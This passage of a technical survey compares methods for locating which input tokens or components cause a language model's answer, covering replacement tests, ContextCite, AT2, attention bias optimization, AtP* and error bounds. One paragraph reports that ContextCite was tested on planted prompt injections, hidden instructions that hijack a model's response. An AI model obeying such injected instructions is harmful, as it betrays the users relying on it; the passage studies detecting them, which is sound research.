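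One can avoid this loophole by replacing each token separately with others of the same kind and recording the absolute change in a target chosen beforehand, such as the logit of the answer minus the logit of a foil that does not appear among the replacements. The tokens to test are the highest-scoring token, three neighbours on each side, and five controls from elsewhere in the text. Replacing each of these 12 tokens five times, with a different token each time, takes 61 forward passes, including one for the original text. Replacing every token of a 4,000-token prompt five times would take 20,000.

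A single replacement is not enough because the result depends on which word is substituted, as Jin and colleagues found when they replaced the same tokens twice.

The numbers below are invented for the line 'the password is "Yin"', with the highlight on "is". The five controls are in other parts of the prompt, and the line's first word is left out for brevity.

| Token | Position | Changes in the target | Mean | Standard deviation |
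|---|---|---|---|---|
| "password" | 2 | 0.9, 0.2, 1.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| "is" (highlighted) | 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Opening quotation mark | 4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| "Yin" | 5 | 5.1, 4.6, 6.0, 5.5, 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.56 |
| Closing quotation mark | 6 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Controls | elsewhere | 25 values between 0.0 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

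"Yin" has the largest effect, 4.4 more than "password". This difference is about eight times the spread between replacements of either word. The highlight's offset, the signed distance defined earlier, is $3 - 5 = -2$.

When the gap is smaller, a permutation test can show whether it exceeds the spread. The test pools the ten changes for the two leading tokens, divides them into two groups of five in every possible way, and counts how often the difference between the group means is at least as large as the observed one. There are 252 possible divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.004. With two replacements per token there are only 6, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.17. It is better to draw new replacements for this test, because the leading token may rank first by chance.

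If the two leading tokens are still too close to separate, the result should include both offsets. If a control has the largest effect, the cause lies outside the neighbourhood and the search has to widen. If no token stands out from the controls, the text may state the same fact more than once, in which case all copies need to be replaced together. When a framing word like "is" shows a small effect, deleting the word is a useful additional check.

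A single offset may be an accident. Over a few hundred prompts, a cluster of offsets just before the cause would suggest that the method highlights framing words, while a cluster just after it could reflect copying. If the highlight stays at the first position when the cause moves, the method probably has a position preference like the one in the null tasks.

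## Do scores fitted to interventions locate the cause better?

Replacing every token of a long prompt one at a time takes thousands of model runs. Researchers can avoid most of these runs by changing many parts of the prompt at once, recording how the output changes, and fitting scores to the results. These scores are based on measured effects, but they still depend on the chosen intervention and on which relationships the fitted function can represent.

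### Random ablations and a linear fit

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, asked which parts of a supplied text led a model to write a given statement. Their method splits the text into sources, usually sentences, and ablates (deletes) a random selection, keeping each source with probability one half. It then computes the probability $p(v)$ that the model would still write the statement, where the vector $v$ has a 1 for each source kept and a 0 for each source deleted. After $n$ such ablations, it fits a linear model to the log-odds of the statement:

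$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{p(v_i)}{1-p(v_i)} - b - w\cdot v_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The weight $w_j$ is the score of source $j$. The last term, known as LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the method can use fewer ablations than there are sources if only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both nearly equaled the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

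On Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, scores fitted to 32 ablations matched or beat scores from gradient norm, average attention, text similarity and deleting each sentence separately. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. These tests measured how well the scores predicted the effects of further ablations, which favours a method fitted to ablations.

Planting a known cause avoids this problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text that hijack the model's response. ContextCite ranked the injected source first more than 95% of the time. But a successful injection is an unusually strong cause, and finding the right source is easier than finding the right token.

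### Repeated facts and framing words

With many ablations and no LASSO term, each source's weight is its average effect on the target over all selections of the other sources. Suppose the target is 1 if at least one copy of a fact remains, and 0 otherwise. A copy then affects the target only when all the others are removed. The table gives the score of one copy when the weights are fitted directly to this target.

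| Copies of the fact | Deleting one copy | Fit to random ablations | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

When a fact appears twice, random ablations detect both copies, which single deletions miss, but they are less reliable when it appears five times. Only one random selection in 32 removes all five copies, so a run of 32 ablations has a 36% chance of never removing the fact completely. Deleting more than half of the sources each time would help. With two copies, the fit also implies that deleting one would lower the target by 0.5, when in fact it would change nothing.

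Fitted scores can also be nearly equal for a name and its framing word when the two interact. In the earlier two-token password model, the fit reproduces the Shapley values, which are 0.259 for the name and 0.241 for the framing word.

Fitting the same linear model to random same-kind replacements gives the name a score of 1.0 and the neighbour 0, as single replacements did. The choice of intervention therefore matters more here than the fitting procedure. But fitting to replacements requires suitable alternatives for every token, which are harder to produce automatically than deletions.

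### Learning which attention heads to use

ContextCite has to repeat its ablations for every new prompt. AT2, from the 2025 paper by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns from ablations once and then scores new prompts from their attention weights. The score of source $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to the source while the model writes the statement, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the statement's tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the weight on that head and is the same for all prompts.

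To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and ran 32 random ablations on each, about 64,000 forward passes in total. They ablated tokens by preventing every head from attending to them. The training loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\operatorname{corr}_v\left(\sum_i v_i \tau_i,\ \log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\right)$$

where corr is the Pearson correlation across ablations. Training thus looks for coefficients that make the summed scores of the remaining sources rise and fall with the log-odds of the statement. The coefficients start out equal, which is the same as averaging attention over all heads.

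AT2's training used single tokens as sources and whole sentences as statements. The tests scored both tokens and sentences, on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. AT2 performed about as well as fitting each prompt separately with a substantial number of ablations, and consistently better than gradient norm and average attention. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task.

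AT2 also needs very little computation for each new prompt. Even when it had to recompute the attention weights, it took less than half the time of a forward pass. After about 2,000 prompts, AT2 has used less computation in total, including its training, than fitting ContextCite with 32 ablations for each prompt.

Separate fits can be noisy when the sources are single tokens, because a long text has far more tokens than the fit has ablations. In one published example, the question was which of two magazines had ceased publication first. The fit with 256 ablations highlighted dozens of fragments, many about other magazines, while AT2 highlighted only the start of the entry on one of the two. The shorter highlight is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

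AT2 can also misplace the cause because it uses only attention from the statement's tokens. The word "password" may affect the answer by changing the hidden state at "Yin", which the model then reads when it answers. Ablating "password" would affect the answer, but AT2 could give the word a low score. If the model first copies the name to a later position and reads it there, AT2 could give that later token a high score instead. Training can reduce the weight of heads that often read such copies, but it can't adjust a head's weight for a single prompt.

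Redundancy is less of a problem for AT2. If a head divides its attention equally between two copies of a fact, AT2 gives both the same score without needing an ablation that removes them together.

### One attention bias for every token

Zhang and colleagues learn scores by increasing or decreasing the attention to each token. Their attention bias optimization adds a number $\alpha_j$ to the attention logit of position $j$, in every head and layer:

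$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \alpha_j\right)$$

It then adjusts the biases to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\alpha_j)$$

The first term rewards biases that make the output token $y$ more likely. The second penalizes high biases and is meant to concentrate the scores on a few tokens. The researchers scale the learned biases to sum to one. They also tried separate biases for each head and layer, but these made the optimization unstable without improving the scores.

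The optimization takes 50 to 200 steps per prompt, each with a forward and a backward pass. In the haystack test described earlier, the method assigned a much larger share of its score to the relevant text than AT2 did, the best of the older methods at these lengths. The last two columns of the table show the ratio of a relevant token's average score to a filler token's, calculated from the published hit ratios.

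| Model and prompt length | Hit ratio, AT2 | Hit ratio, bias optimization | Relevant to filler, AT2 | Relevant to filler, bias optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 1K tokens | 21.15% | 41.75% | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 4K tokens | 6.62% | 18.83% | 3.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B, 10K tokens | 5.59% | 15.43% | 8.2 | 25 |

Bias optimization separates relevant tokens from filler about three times as well as AT2, but 58% of its score still goes to filler at 1K tokens and 85% at 10K. The dilution described earlier explains part of this.

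Bias optimization also did better than AT2 in the earlier test that deleted the lowest-scoring tokens. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly under bias optimization's ranking and 36.2% under AT2's. With half deleted, the figures were 81.7% and 81.2%, so the better ranking mattered only when very few tokens remained.

The loss function has no minimum. Adding the same number to every bias leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so lowering all the biases together reduces the penalty without affecting the output. The final scores therefore depend on where the optimizer starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues start from random biases and acknowledge that results vary between runs, though they attribute this to the irregular shape of the likelihood.

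### Tokens that could have produced the answer

A more basic objection is that the method looks for tokens that make the answer more likely when the model attends to them more. Such a token could produce the answer, but it may not have done so in the original run.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call their scores "causal by construction". Attention logits directly affect the output, so changing them is an intervention. They argue that if more attention to a token reliably makes the answer more likely, the token matters to that answer. They also leave the original attention weights out of the score, because those weights partly reflect position and sentence structure.

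The motivating experiment used a prompt with three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". Without a bias, the model favoured "Yin", which came first. Adding a bias that increased attention to the second password sentence raised the probability of "Vin" from about 14% to about 40% and made it the answer. This is good evidence that attention can control the output. But the sentence with "Vin" was not the source of the original answer, so the experiment also shows that a bias can make the model use information it had passed over.

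Whether the optimization would make this mistake depends on how strongly it penalizes large biases. Suppose one attention head reads "Yin" from the password sentence, with an attention logit of 8. The prompt also mentions a restaurant called "Yin". That mention and 998 filler tokens each have a logit of 0. Both mentions of "Yin" have a value of 1, and the filler tokens have a value of 0. The head outputs 0.749, and deleting the restaurant's name barely changes this.

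A bias of 0.69 on the password raises the output to 0.857, while the restaurant's name needs a bias of 8 to do the same. A method that looked for the smallest bias would clearly choose the password. The sigmoid penalty distinguishes them less sharply because it levels off, rising by 0.17 for the password and 0.50 for the restaurant's name. In practice, 200 steps at the reported learning rate of 0.01 could hardly produce a bias of 8. The objection therefore has little force in this example.

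Scores that must sum to one have to credit some token, even when the model doesn't use the prompt at all. Suppose a prompt mentions Paris and then asks for the capital of France. The model may answer from memory, in which case replacing "Paris" with another city changes nothing. More attention to "Paris" could still make the answer slightly more likely, so "Paris" could receive credit. A ContextCite fit can instead give every source a weight near zero.

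Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct a model's errors on 50 math word problems that it had misread. They chose overlooked words, such as "remaining", by hand and increased the model's attention to them. The model then solved 45 of the problems. Here too, the added attention made the model use a word it had neglected, which can fix an error but doesn't explain the original answer. One of the printed examples has the same final answer, 605, before and after the correction.

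Their toxicity experiment comes closer to testing what the model used, because it removes tokens. Replacing the highest-scoring tokens with spaces lowered the average toxicity of Mistral-7B's output from 0.53 to 0.24, while using AT2's scores lowered it to 0.28. But the scores explained words from a fixed list of toxic terms, not the words the model had written, and the published comparison doesn't include random deletions.

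Prompts that contain the answer twice, once in the sentence that the model uses and once in an unrelated sentence, like the restaurant above, could settle the question. Researchers would replace each mention separately and keep only the prompts where the first replacement changes the model's answer and the second does not. High scores for the unrelated mention would confirm the objection. A second set of prompts, which the model answers from memory, would test whether the method identifies a cause in the prompt when there is none.

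### Learning scores for a model's components

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) applies a learned mask to a model's internal components instead of its input tokens. The components can be attention heads, feed-forward blocks, the connections between them, or individual neurons at each token position. The method learns one set of scores for a whole task, such as completing the sentences about Mary and John.

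Training uses pairs of prompts with different answers. At each step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and gives component $H$, with score $s_H$, the weight

$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k), \qquad \sum_H \alpha_H = k$$

The number $c_k$ makes the weights add up to the budget. Each component then outputs a mixture, with a share $\alpha_H$ of its own value and the rest from the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the first prompt's answer. Because the budget changes at every step, a single ranking has to work for both small and large sets of components. The smaller sets fit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name.

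Its first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. All the scores start at zero, so every component has the same weight $t = k/N$, where $N$ is the number of components. The slope of the sigmoid is then $t(1-t)$. Averaged over all budgets, the first step of ordinary gradient descent changes each score in proportion to

$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_H}\right|_{\alpha = t\mathbf{1}} dt$$

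minus the average of this quantity over all components, with a small error when $N$ is large. This is integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path. Later steps move away from it, because components with high scores now keep more of their own values while the model computes the next gradient.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring components, replaces the values of the others with those from the second prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. A value of 1 means that the logit difference is the same as in the full model, so an average of 5.6 means that the selected components produced a much larger difference in favour of the answer than the full model did.

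This raises the same concern as attention bias optimization. Training rewards a larger logit difference, so it can favour components that promote the answer and discard those that oppose it, even though both help determine the real output. Arora and colleagues recognize this problem with the benchmark and add a measure called compactness, which counts how often the first prompt's answer still wins and gives more weight to small sets of components. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component. Training more often with small budgets put it ahead but made its results on the original measure somewhat worse.

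The method therefore improves on gradients most clearly on a measure that gives higher scores for exaggerating the answer. Its rankings of attention heads were similar to those of the weaker gradient methods, but its rankings of feed-forward blocks differed.

None of this directly locates an input token, because token mixing can carry information from "Yin" to a neuron at another position. Applying the mask to token embeddings would avoid this problem. If the prompt pairs also differed in suitable words, the method would learn from replacements instead of gaps.

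### What the extra computation buys

| Method | Units scored | Cost before use | Cost per new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Usually sentences | None | 32 to 256 forward passes |
| AT2 | Tokens or sentences | About 64,000 forward passes | Less than half a forward pass |
| Attention bias optimization | Tokens | None | 50 to 200 forward and backward passes |
| Matryoshka attribution | Internal components | 500 to 5,000 training steps per task | None, but the scores describe the task |

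AT2 suits screening many prompts, and ContextCite suits finding the relevant sentence in a few. Attention bias optimization has the best published results for separating relevant tokens from filler in the haystack test, but it can have the saturation problem that GIM is meant to correct.

In the earlier example of a password stated twice, the gradient for one copy's attention logit is only 0.0017. The penalty's gradient at a bias of zero is 0.025 even with the smallest reported $\lambda$. If the answer's log-probability changes by the same amount as the head's output, the penalty would therefore lower the biases of both copies along with those of the filler. In a long prompt where the password receives only 76% of the attention, the gradient is 0.18, well above the penalty's. This may be one reason the method does well on long prompts, though a real model has many heads and they need not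 all be saturated.

For a single answer, the optimization also takes more compute than the 61 forward passes of the replacement test described earlier. AT2 can choose the candidate tokens for that test with almost no extra compute.

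## Can the error be bounded?

A guarantee for an attribution method may cover the sum of its scores, the gap between a score and the measured effect of an intervention, or the chance that a shortlist of high-scoring tokens omits a cause. The sum is the easiest to guarantee, and integrated gradients and Shapley values do so by construction, but this guarantee is the least useful for finding the token behind an answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the same method produces different maps for different questions about the same generated text, so any guarantee must also specify the question it covers.

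### A correct total leaves the location open

Completeness is a single equation, so in a prompt of 4,000 tokens, 3,999 scores could take any value and the last one could still make the total right. In the two-token password model, any two scores that add up to 0.5 are complete, including 0 and 0.5. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy this condition, but they rank the two tokens in opposite orders.

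Attributions that sum exactly over other units, such as concepts, have the same limit. In Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues placed a layer of human-readable concepts just before the output layer, so that each logit is the exact sum of its parts. The parts show how much each concept adds to the logit, but not which token activated the concept.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.

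The theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's score and wants to infer how the output responds when that feature moves within a chosen distance of its actual value. It assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the chosen range. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

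Under these assumptions, every score is compatible with every behaviour inside the range. If a rule based on the score labels every rising model as rising with at least 90% probability, it also labels some falling model as rising with at least 90% probability, which is no better than guessing.

If a model uses only one feature, linearity gives all the other features a score of zero, so completeness forces that feature's score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$. Changing the model's output at the baseline $x'$ can give this score any value without affecting the output near $x$.

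Tokens are discrete, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. They also extend it to groups of features, which would cover the components of an embedding.

The theorem describes the worst case, which a trained language model may not be. With some baselines, integrated gradients found planted tokens far more often than chance. Completeness and linearity can't explain that success, so it must depend on something about the trained model that a developer would have to check separately.

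Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks on five tables of data and three image collections, but not on text. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

### From a slope to a replacement

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient does not satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change to that feature is small enough, where how small it must be depends on the model's curvature.

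Suppose that a replacement changes a token's embedding from $x_i$ to $x_i + \Delta$. Multiplying the gradient by $\Delta$ gives a first-order estimate of the effect. To find its error, let $g(t)$ be the target when the embedding is $x_i + t\Delta$. The true effect, $g(1) - g(0)$, is the integral of $g'(t)$, and integration by parts turns it into

$$f(x_i + \Delta) - f(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot \Delta + \int_0^1 (1 - t)\, \Delta^\top H(x_i + t\Delta)\, \Delta\; dt$$

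Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to this embedding, with the other tokens held fixed. The integral is the Taylor remainder, the exact gap between the estimate and the effect. If the curvature along the path never exceeds $K$, the gap is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} K \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$. Gradient times input is the estimate for replacing the embedding with zeros, with the sign reversed.

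The two-token model, $f = c \cdot \sigma(4(n-1))$, illustrates the bound. The model is linear in the name $c$, and its curvature in the neighbour $n$ is at most 1.54.

| Change | Estimate | True effect | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lee" replaces "Yin" ($c$ from 1 to −1) | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| A synonym replaces "is" ($n$ stays at 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The neighbour fades by a tenth ($n$ from 1 to 0.9) | −0.100 | −0.099 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
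| The neighbour disappears ($n$ from 1 to 0) | −1.000 | −0.482 | 0.518 | 0.770 |

With real replacements, the gradient ranks the name first and makes no error. In this model, gradient times input ranked the neighbour above the name because it estimated the effect of the wrong change.

The bound for deleting the neighbour is correct but too wide to show whether the neighbour matters more than the name. It places the drop between 0.23 and 1.77, and deleting the name causes a drop of 0.50. We can be sure which of two effects is larger only if their estimates differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. A valid bound requires the largest curvature along the whole path. Measuring the curvature only at the actual input would be misleading, because it is exactly zero there.

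### Why a new word is a large step

Curvature bounds on the error work well for small steps, because halving a step halves the estimate but quarters the bound. Replacing one token with another can't be done in a small step, because the step has to reach the other token's embedding. If the two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is about 1.41 times that length, which is longer than the step from either one to zero.

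Layer normalization makes the error from large steps worse. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) derives the error for a simplified version that divides a vector by its length. When the old and new words' embeddings are at right angles, the error is as large as the normalized vector itself, because the linear estimate adds the new word but keeps the old one at full strength. Treating the divisor as a constant, as in the later GIM method, removes the error in this example but usually increases it when the two vectors are close.

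A bound for a whole language model would have to cover every such nonlinearity in every layer. One forward pass with the token replaced gives the exact effect, so there is little reason to compute the bound for a single token. The gradient is more useful for choosing which of many replacements to run.

### How AtP* reduces missed causes

Kramár and colleagues use the gradient in this way for internal components. They use activation patching as the reference, which means running the model on one prompt but giving one component the value it has on another. One of their prompt pairs asks which country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, and with 1,024 tokens, a model the size of Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position.

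Attribution patching (AtP) estimates each component's effect by multiplying its change in value by the gradient. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Researchers then patch the components with the highest estimates to measure their real effects. This check exposes false positives but misses false negatives, because components with low estimates are never tested. The method AtP* therefore targets two causes of false negatives.

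The first source of error is a saturated attention softmax. Suppose a head puts 99.3% of its weight on the password, and swapping in a key from the other prompt would reduce this to 0.7%. The weight drops by 0.987, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.066. AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

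False negatives also arise when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a model with 24 layers, if the indirect effect runs through one later layer, the average is 0.053, which is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate.

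Kramár and colleagues tested these corrections on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives, and the corrections further reduced its misses. Cancellation may not explain all of the gain from GradDrop. Of the three neurons where GradDrop helped most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

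The corrections don't bound the error of any score. The tests compared rankings, not the sizes of the estimated effects.

### A bound on what the search missed

To bound the remaining false negatives, Kramár and colleagues first set aside the components with the highest estimates, 1,024 of them in one example. They then patch random subsets of components and compare, for each remaining component, the average effect of the subsets that contain it ($\bar{\imath}_+$) with that of the subsets that don't ($\bar{\imath}_-$). To test whether its true effect could be as large as $\theta$, they compute

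$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{\imath}_+ - \bar{\imath}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and $m$ the number of subsets in each group. A large $t$ gives a small p-value and rules out an effect of that size. The result for the whole model uses the largest p-value of any remaining component. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ that the test can still rule out at the chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

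The same test could work for token replacements. Suppose each untested token in a 4,000-token prompt has a 3% chance of being replaced in each of 2,000 runs, and the effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if none of these tokens matters, the largest difference would be about 0.25 by chance, and the 99% bound would be about 0.4. That would be enough to rule out having missed a word like "password", which had a mean effect of 0.8 in the invented replacement test for the password line. This takes half as many runs as replacing every token once, but halving the bound would take 8,000 runs.

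The bound depends on the effects of separate components roughly adding up. Kramár and colleagues show that if pairs of components interact with strength $\sigma_{nn'}$, and each enters a subset with probability $p$, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{I}(n)] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \ne n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

At $p = 0.03$, interactions that total −10 would cancel a true effect of 0.3. Over 4,000 tokens, that total averages only −0.0025 per token. The test also assumes that the effects of the subsets are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the effects and found this mostly true, but suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the measured effects, may be more reliable.

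The test can miss redundant causes even when it works as intended. If removing either copy of a password alone has no effect but removing both lowers the target by 1, the expected estimate for each copy is just 0.03. The test would correctly show that no single token has a large effect, but it would miss both copies. Self-repair inside the model can hide components in the same way.

### What carries over to input tokens

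AtP* separately scores every neuron and every head's query, key, value and output at each token position. A high score at the closing quotation mark therefore means that the model's computation at that position was important, perhaps using information copied from "Yin".

Treating the token embeddings as the components would give scores for the input. GradDrop and the random-subset test would work without changes. The softmax correction would need more work. A new token changes queries, keys and values at many positions and layers, so recomputing one softmax captures only part of its effect.

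An embedding is also the entire residual stream at its position before the first layer, and Kramár and colleagues expect AtP to be less accurate for such large components. They recommend ordinary patching in those cases or, if that takes too many runs, patching in blocks. For example, one could split a 4,000-token prompt into 63 blocks of at most 64 tokens. If one token clearly dominates, patching each block and then each token in the block with the largest effect would find it in at most 127 runs, regardless of which token the attribution method highlighted.

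### Do bounds hold for new prompts?

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) examined when attribution scores for attention heads predict the effects of interventions. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. The target is the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful". Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changes the target by $\Delta$, the count effect. The attribution $F$ of a set of heads is the part of this change that their outputs add directly.

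Li and colleagues prove that attribution differs from the effect of an intervention by at most $\varepsilon$ if the combined error from later layers is at most $\varepsilon$. This is close to restating the assumption, and they stress that nothing about the architecture guarantees a small $\varepsilon$. Across 500 sets of heads for each ordering of the symbols, attribution had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of removing the heads. Correlation doesn't bound the error either, since scores that were always twice the true effect would have a correlation of 1.

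Even a small $\varepsilon$ would not guarantee that a result holds for new inputs. Li and colleagues score how much of the count effect, $\Delta$, an intervention explains, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for an exact match. If $F$ is 1 with no error on two kinds of prompt, but $\Delta$ is 1 on the first and 2 on the second, the score falls from 1 to 0.5. An error also changes the score more when $\Delta$ is small. On Pythia-410M, $\Delta$ was 0.239 with all the Bs first and 3.184 in random order, so an error of 0.1 could change the score by 0.42 in the first case and by 0.03 in the second.

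Measured transfer was just as uneven. When the researchers selected eight heads on one ordering and patched them on another, the scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, although the symbols and their counts were the same. Heads selected on symbolic prompts transferred partly to ordinary language. Removing eight heads selected only on symbolic yes-or-no prompts lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing heads selected on the report questions lowered it by 15.2.

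Li and colleagues also calculate how many prompts are needed to find the heads with the highest attribution. With $M$ heads and $n$ independent pairs of prompts, all the estimated scores are within

$$\nu \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2M/\delta)}{n}}$$

of their true averages with probability $1 - \delta$, where $\nu$ bounds the spread of the scores between pairs. For the 384 heads of Pythia-410M, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, this is $0.44\,\nu$. The guarantee covers the attribution ranking and not the ranking by real effect, so more prompts can make a wrong shortlist more certain. It also has no direct counterpart for tokens, because the same head appears in every prompt, but the word at position 812 of one prompt has no fixed counterpart in the next.

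### Certificates for tokens

Recent work on certified attribution mostly guarantees stability. A highlight is stable if the prediction from the highlighted text alone stays the same when more of the input is added. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces this strict condition with a probability estimated from random samples. Earlier certificates relied on heavily smoothed classifiers and were often too conservative. The new certificate works with any attribution method and was tested on images and text.

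A stable highlight can still miss the cause. Suppose a highlight leaves out "Yin" in a 4,000-token prompt, and each test adds 40 random tokens from the prompt to the highlight. Only 1% of the tests include "Yin", so the prediction could stay the same in the other 99% and still differ from the model's original answer.

Another limit concerns claims about models in general. When features are correlated, equally accurate models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. No ranking that puts one feature above the other can then be right for all those models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof, with decision trees and linear regression among its examples. The result doesn't rule out a definite answer for one trained model.

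Bilodeau and colleagues show that querying a single model directly at random points near the input can detect a sensitive feature with any desired reliability, provided that the output can't change faster than a known rate. If that rate is 1, and a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by 1%, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five queries. With ten features that vary together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

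Token replacement doesn't need a known rate, because the possible replacements form a finite list. If a share $q$ of the suitable replacements changes the target by more than a chosen threshold, $n$ random replacements miss all of them with probability $(1 - q)^n$. The replacement test described earlier uses five per token, so it would miss a cause 3% of the time if half of the replacements have an effect, but 59% of the time if only a tenth do. In the second case, bringing the risk below 5% takes 29 replacements.

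Trying 29 replacements for each of 4,000 tokens would take 116,000 forward passes. Testing only a highlighted token and its three neighbours on each side would take 203, but the guarantee would then cover only those seven tokens. The rest of the prompt would still need something like the random-subset test.
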